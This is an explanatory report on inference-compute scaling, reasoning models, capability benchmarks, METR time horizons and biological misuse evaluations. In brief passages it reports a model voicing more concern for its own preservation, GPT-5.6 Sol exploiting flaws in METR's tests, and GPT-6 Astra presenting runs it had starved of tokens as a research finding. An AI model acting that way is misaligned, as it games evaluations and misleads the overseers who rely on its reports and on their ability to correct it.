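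Mathematics word problems have no equivalent check when the answer is unknown. On the MATH benchmark, a small Llama model's coverage, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, though some of these correct answers may have been lucky. When voting or a learned scoring model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. These methods rarely picked the correct answer when few of the attempts had reached it.

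Voting is the simplest of these methods. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for chains of thought, and it requires no checker or extra training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it can work even when the model is usually wrong. If 30% of attempts give the right number and the rest scatter over 14 wrong numbers at 5% each, the right number wins a large vote. But if 40% of attempts make the same mistake, adding more attempts makes the wrong number more likely to win. According to the guide, returns start to diminish at about 40 attempts.

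In its first results for o1, OpenAI reported scores on the 2024 AIME of 74.4% with one attempt per problem, 83.3% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o, the earlier model used for comparison, scored 9.3% with one attempt and 13.4% with a vote among 64, according to the announcement's table, though the announcement's text gives 12%. With one attempt, o1 already led by about 65 percentage points, so voting explains only a small part of its lead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, making 64 attempts instead of one raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

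A programming contest shows how much the choice among candidate answers can matter. OpenAI entered a specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs, chose which 50 to submit partly by testing them, and scored 213 points. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without a selection method, because the contest's grader identified the correct programs.

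### Small models with more time

If extra attempts can make up for a weaker model, a developer could train a smaller one and use the saved computation for inference. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested this on the MATH benchmark with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained the model to revise its own wrong answers in sequence. They also trained another model to score each step of a solution, so that a search could pursue the most promising of many partial solutions.

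The best method depended on how hard a question was for the model. Revision worked well on easier questions, where the first draft was often nearly right. On harder questions, fresh attempts or a search tended to work better, because the model needed a different approach. By matching the method to the difficulty, Snell and colleagues beat the standard approach (sample many answers and keep the one with the top score) with about a quarter of the computation. That figure somewhat overstates the reduction, since it leaves out the 2,048 attempts per question they used to estimate difficulty.

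They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once, giving both the same total compute for training and use. Pre-training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and generating text takes roughly 2. A model with M times the parameters multiplies both costs by M. For the same total, the smaller model can therefore multiply its inference compute by

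$$M+3(M-1)\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}$$

where the two D terms are the number of tokens in pre-training and the number the model will generate in use. With M = 14, a developer who expects to generate only 0.16 tokens for every training token can give the small model about 258 times as much computation per question. At 22 tokens for every training token, the multiplier is only about 16, because the saving on training has to cover far more answers.

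The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, especially with light use, while the large model was usually better for the hardest questions and for heavy use. This is consistent with the formula for repeated attempts, since even hundreds of attempts help little when p is close to zero.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports an even wider gap in size. With a search method suited to each model and problem, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and AIME. Competition mathematics is a favorable case, though, because it needs little factual knowledge. Snell and colleagues chose MATH because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs.

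### The price of o3's ARC-AGI score

The most famous demonstration of inference compute came in December 2024. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. People find them easy, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives results for a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles:

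| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The high-compute setting solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

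The costs are estimates based on the later price of o3-pro. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and it confirmed in April 2025 that the released o3 was a different version. Even so, the low-compute score was far above GPT-4o's best, and ARC Prize called it a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks.

Charts of such results can make the gains look cheaper than they are. On a logarithmic compute axis, like the one in OpenAI's chart for o1, a straight line has the form

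$$S=a+b\log_{10}C$$

where S is the score and C is the compute. Each tenfold increase in C adds b points. If the first b points require 9 extra units of compute, the next b require 90 and the next 900. The two o3 results work out at about 5.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 12.5 points would take about 230 times more compute again, or over $1 million per puzzle. Two results are too few to establish a trend, and scores usually level off near the top, but this gives an idea of how steep the cost becomes.

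Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), and adds that exponentially rising cost is typical of brute force. Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling curves look much like o1's over the middle of their range. Ord guesses that o1 does better than plain repeated sampling, but notes that OpenAI's chart can't show this because its compute axis has no numbers. The o3 results are also hard to compare with o1's, because nobody had tested the two models at the same cost per puzzle. Ord later found the same kind of straight line in Epoch AI's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the hardest level of MATH.

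A benchmark score is therefore one point on a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the inference compute it was allowed. This makes the UK AI Security Institute's tests at several token budgets informative, and it means that limits based only on training compute can miss part of what a model can do. Forethought suggests that, to show real progress, a new model's curve should be steeper than the old one's or level off at a higher score.

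Ord also used past trends to estimate when o3's result would become affordable. If the cost of a given result falls about fourfold each year, a thousandfold reduction takes five years, so models would match o3's high-compute score at human-level cost around 2030. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% on the same benchmark in July 2026, 19 months after the o3 preview. This doesn't settle Ord's forecast, which was about cost, but it shows that o3's 87.5% was a poor guide to what models would soon achieve.

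### When longer reasoning is wasted or harmful

Reasoning models often keep reasoning after they have enough to answer, which researchers call overthinking. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut off a small distilled DeepSeek model's chains of thought and made it answer immediately. With the first 75% of its reasoning, the model kept over 90% of the answers it had originally got right, and with the first half it kept about three-quarters. Stopping early also corrected some answers that had originally been wrong.

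Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers more when they were shorter. On a set of olympiad problems, an even smaller model wrote 46.3% less and its accuracy rose by 4.6%. This kind of overthinking is mostly a waste of money, and training can reduce it. The last quarter of the reasoning still has some use, though, since the model in the cut-off experiment lost up to a tenth of its correct answers without it.

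Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models keep reasoning by inserting "Wait" each time a model was about to end its chain of thought. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000. Dividing a 16,000-token budget among several separate chains and taking a vote on their answers gave accuracy up to 22% higher than using it for one long chain.

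They explain this by how much the model's answers vary. A little extra reasoning makes the answers more varied, so more of them are correct, but too much variety makes fewer of them correct. The measurements fit this explanation, though they checked the answers of only one small model. All three models in the study were also distilled, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the experimenters forced them to keep reasoning well past the point where they would have stopped. The results are therefore better evidence against forcing a model to continue than against letting it decide how long to reason.

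In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on tasks designed to expose inverse scaling, in which performance falls as a resource, here the length of the reasoning, increases. In one task, the prompt said that the user had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2. With the statistics, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the prompt contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

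That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. A chain of thought may be long because the model has already made a mistake. When they instead asked R1 for different amounts of reasoning, they didn't see this drop. Claude Opus 4 did worse with more reasoning under both methods, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself caused the decline.

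OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distractions but had trouble with simple questions worded like famous paradoxes. Adding distractions improved its accuracy on these questions, perhaps because they made the paradox harder to recognize. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led several models to give weight to irrelevant factors, and showing them a few worked examples largely fixed this. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned longer.

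Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, on which Ghosal and colleagues had seen small models get worse. So inverse scaling seems to depend on the model, the task and how the extra reasoning comes about. It is a good reason to test models at several reasoning lengths, but it doesn't contradict the broad gains from inference compute.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

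In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a much stronger claim about the limits of reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust exactly. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, an actor could not be left with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent was there. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

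On the smallest puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or beat reasoning models given the same number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

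Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen identified two real faults. Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves, which at about 10 tokens each comes to about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the models had received zeros for not solving it. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river puzzles with six or more pairs.

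Neither fault explains the failures on smaller puzzles. The models began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, and 8 disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that this is well within the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came around move 40, and stopping early wouldn't cause a wrong move.

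The collapse more likely comes from small errors adding up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes a 5-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time, an 8-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and a 10-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) about 3 times in 100,000, so its score collapses even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random token choices cause the errors, because R1 still collapsed when it always picked the most likely token. That rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it.

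The failures on the river puzzle are harder to explain by accumulated errors. Models mostly failed it with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and 99% accuracy per move would have been enough to solve it about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. If so, their planning at the time relied heavily on familiarity, and this is probably the strongest finding in the paper.

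Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That's a fair point about the puzzle as a test, but in practice a model that can write and run the program has solved the problem. The tests did not let models run code.

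The broad conclusion is out of date, because whatever stopped the models of early 2025 was not a fundamental barrier to solving new puzzles. The Apple experiments used o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released by early 2025, and the puzzle sizes at which those models failed are little guide to the limits of later ones. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, is a better test of whether reasoning models can handle unfamiliar problems. In December 2024, ARC Prize expected o3 to score perhaps under 30% on it even with high compute. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition, which strictly limited computation, reached 24%. They call the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to a single task, the year's defining theme. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%,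 according to ARC Prize.

More computation still brings diminishing returns. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI at both "high" and "max" effort, where there was little left to gain, and "max" added only about two points on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a newer set of interactive puzzles, notes that models' scores typically level off as they spend longer reasoning. Claude Opus 5 also had the best score on those puzzles in July 2026, at 30.2%.

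## How far and how fast capabilities rose

The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, appeared in January 2025. Writing had finished in early December 2024, just before OpenAI announced the first results for o3, including the ARC-AGI score described above, so Bengio added a late note about them. By autumn the field had changed too much for an update to wait until the next annual edition, and in October Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published a shorter interim report, the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

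They attributed most of the year's progress to reinforcement learning that taught models to reason step by step, and to using more computation when answering. Earlier advances had come mainly from building larger models. In an article published with the update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the gains had come "largely without the need for larger training runs", and inferred that developers would probably find more such techniques.

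Greater reliance on post-training made progress harder to foresee. Bigger pre-training runs raise benchmark scores fairly predictably, and a developer preparing one must first buy chips and build data centers, which outsiders can see. A new post-training method can arrive without such warning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Pre-training still mattered, though. The four largest training runs up to then all produced models released in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

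### Benchmark scores

Bengio and colleagues chose three benchmarks to illustrate the change. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that experts wrote in over 100 fields. FrontierMath contains math problems that take experts hours or days to solve. GPQA Diamond is the set of hard science questions mentioned earlier.

| Benchmark | Best score around the start of 2025 | Best score in October 2025 |
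|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | 85% |

The best models went from 25 mistakes per hundred questions on GPQA Diamond to 15, although the gain on that test looks the smallest. A perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam may not be worth aiming for. The First Key Update cites an analysis by the research organization FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

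Scores on FrontierMath have since come close to the maximum. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, and the newsletter Latent Space gives the more exact figure of 97.6%. The 25% from 2025 was probably for the easier tiers, in which case the comparison understates the improvement. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles on which the best score in July 2026 had been 30.2%.

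Some of the 2025 scores may be partly due to memorization. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, in which models reproduced up to 35% of the benchmark's text word for word, compared with 18% for similar coding tests. On a programming benchmark designed to exclude familiar problems, the top reasoning model of 2025 solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without external tools. Rephrasing questions could also cut a reasoning model's performance by up to 65%.

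In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new and the contest requires full proofs, so memorization is a poor explanation for the results.

It can't explain the solution of open problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions that software can check, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson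 noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

### How METR measures a time horizon

Models reach the top scores on benchmarks too quickly for any one benchmark to show a long trend, and a score on one is a poor predictor of a score on another. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, looked for a scale that would fit both weak and strong models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

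METR measures human times by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of a single slow attempt compared with an ordinary average. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

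METR then gives the model the same tasks, along with software that lets it run programs and see the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, each model gets six runs per task, and automatic scoring decides whether a run succeeded. Reviewers check runs that look like cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With the human time on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

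$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is 1/2.

The horizon at 80% success is about one-fifth as long as at 50%, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In the formula, that corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 24-minute tasks 80% of the time and 20-hour tasks about 12% of the time. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a rough estimate of around 35 seconds, so the tasks a model can do dependably are much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

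METR (2026) explains that a model's time horizon measures how much human labor it can replace at a 50% success rate. People often misread it as the time the model can work without help, but the model usually finishes much faster than the person. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

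The human times also come from people who were new to the project. Someone who already knew the code would often be much faster, so a two-hour task here is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

### How fast the horizon grew

In March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170.

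| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

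The doubling time was still 196 days, or about seven months, across the whole period since 2019. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, or nearly sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days for those released since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year, though the last figure is based on fewer models.

The new tasks explain part of this. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the originals. But growth was faster after 2023 with either set, so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration. In its first announcement, METR was fairly confident only that the horizon doubled between one and four times a year. The 131-day figure gives 2.8 doublings a year, which is within that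 range, and the 89-day figure gives 4.1, roughly at its upper limit.

The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide because METR has few long tasks. Even the enlarged set has only 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

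That shortage became acute in 2026. After METR corrected an error in its calculations, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. On the same day it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimate is best read as a lower limit.

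METR had more trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, and the estimate depended on how the evaluators counted those runs. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR (2026) considers none of these estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

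By October, METR had published no usable horizon for any newer leading model. Metavert gives METR's latest fit as a doubling every 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. That shows no sign of a slowdown up to the last models METR could measure, but METR's horizons don't show whether the pace has held since then.

### How much of the speed-up came from reasoning

The timing of the acceleration suggests that reasoning models caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to results up to a certain date, checking how well it predicted the following months, and repeating this with later dates. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The best fit across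 the three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

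This analysis can't isolate the effect of reasoning training because, over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more inference compute, and had them write longer chains of thought. Several other accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well as the two lines. All three measures that sped up also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easiest.

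In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain as an equivalent increase in training compute. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's older models, then used the curve to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much, although o1 had probably taken less than 20% more compute than GPT-4o. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold.

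Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts the normal growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes around 20 months. If the central estimate is right, reasoning therefore brought forward well over a year of progress on these tests.

Users could switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning, which makes it possible to divide the gain roughly between training and longer reasoning. About half of the model's improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared without extended reasoning, and the other half came from letting it reason for longer. (If the total gain is tenfold, each half is about threefold, because the two multiply.) Attributing the first half to reasoning training assumes that this training was the only important difference between the two models. Anthropic called the newer model an upgraded version of the older one, which could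 cover other changes, so the estimate for training is probably less reliable than the estimate for longer reasoning.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the rise in capabilities to better tool use and greater reliability as well as better reasoning. Tool use may have improved partly because of better agent software, which passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. METR's simplest version, ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the outcome and repeats. Companies have put far more work into products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

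*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found no significant advantage from using either product. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's own Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the time horizon estimate.

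The test compared ways of organizing the model's work, and the model had tools in every version. The results make it unlikely that refined agent software caused the longer horizons, but they show little about how much the tools contribute. Claude Code and Codex were also built for sessions in which a person checks in, but no one did so in the test, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help.

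Long chains of thought don't fully explain the longer horizon either. A commenter in the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept up with o1 on software tasks without being a reasoning model, and suspects that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on code. This is a guess, since the training method is undisclosed. If it's right, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards began lengthening the horizon before models wrote long chains of thought.

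There is firmer evidence that the networks themselves have improved. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model without any written reasoning and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Their tasks differed from METR's, so the two sets of horizons aren't directly comparable. The estimate is also rough because Astra came close to the top of their test set. Astra improved most clearly on puzzles and other problems with many dependent steps. It now solves in a single pass problems that earlier models would have had to work out in writing. This may be because of larger pre-training runs or because training on written reasoning also improves immediate answers.

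Reasoning training thus looks like the main cause of the jump in mathematics and programming that began in late 2024, but its share of later gains is less certain. Epoch AI predicted that growth in reinforcement learning compute would soon slow to fourfold a year, the same rate as training compute overall, and that progress might slow with it. OpenAI credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, so developers have evidently not relied on reasoning training alone.

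### Benchmarks and real work

The models tested on ordinary office work did much worse than the Olympiad results might suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation that specialists mostly judged realistic. In a simulated small software company, the best agent completed 30% of 175 tasks such as finding information and writing emails. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

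Models improved most at programming, but their effect on developers' productivity was mixed. The best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from almost none at the start of 2024. In large workplace experiments, developers who had AI code completion finished 26% more tasks. But AI tools made developers 19% slower in a controlled study of 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well.

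Automatic grading accounts for some of the gap. METR's *Notes* describe a 2026 study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean only about 30% of the fixes were usable. METR's time-horizon tasks have the same weakness, since they have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

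Newer tests are closer to paid work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and measures how often human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had better agent software, so not all of the sixfold rise is due to the models.

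The same model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that reproduces weeks-long projects with thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that no model met even half of the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks.

Even good scores on tests like these wouldn't prove that a model could take over a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and found their tasks too self-contained to show that a model could do one.

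Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

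A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

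This is strong evidence against reading benchmark scores as measures of employability, especially because two models with nearly equal benchmark results differed by 17 points. It is weaker evidence that AI can't do any of Epoch AI's work. Before the October report, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. As they remove more tasks for this reason, failure on all the remaining ones will show less about how much of the work AI has already taken over.

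## Biological and cyber misuse

Test scores are also an uncertain guide to how much a reasoning model could help someone do serious harm. In 2025 the best models overtook specialists on written questions about laboratory work and steadily improved at breaking into test systems. Finding out whether these abilities would carry over to real laboratories or networks was much harder.

### Why dependent steps matter more than facts

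Many dangerous facts are already public, but turning them into a weapon, or turning a software flaw into a working attack, takes a long series of interdependent steps. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), drawing on advice from biosecurity specialists, describes this process for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one that demands knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has bottlenecks. Anthropic therefore expects most of a model's contribution to come from repeated help over a long period, and its safeguards don't aim to block single, widely available facts.

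A single bottleneck can cancel most of the benefit of good advice. In the earlier ten-step example, 95% reliability at each step gave a 60% chance of finishing. If one of those steps depends on manual skill and works only 10% of the time, the whole procedure works about 6% of the time, and even perfect advice on the other nine steps could raise that only to 10%.

Troubleshooting lets someone find the step that failed and repeat it instead of giving up or starting again. Finding a software flaw is similar, because the attacker guesses how a program might fail, tests the guess and revises it. Reasoning training seems to help more with this kind of work than with recall, since DeepSeek-R1 improved only slightly on obscure facts.

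### Models against experts in biology

OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024 under rules that allowed release only if a model's risks were rated medium or below, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) rated the model medium for chemical and biological threats and low for cybersecurity. It found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It concluded that o1 couldn't enable non-experts to create such a threat, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills.

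Forty-six biology experts compared other experts' answers with those from a version of o1 that lacked the final safety training. They preferred the model's answers in 75% of comparisons on accuracy and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out. The model was weaker at finding faults in laboratory protocols, scoring below the median PhD scientist's 42% on a set of 108 questions.

Within months, models had also outscored experts on a test of troubleshooting. In early 2025 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and others released the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to eWeek, its 322 questions test basic knowledge, image interpretation, and tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work. TIME reported that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while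 o3 scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%.

The scores look low partly because of the question format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists several statements, and the answer must identify all the correct ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74^5). At 85% per statement, the figure is 44%, so a fairly small improvement in judgement can double the score. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though they could use any resources except language models and colleagues.

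Even so, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 also did about twice as well as experts on the text-only questions, so its lead didn't depend on interpreting images. The same knowledge could speed up research on preventing infectious diseases, as AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* points out, so removing it from models would give up that potential benefit.

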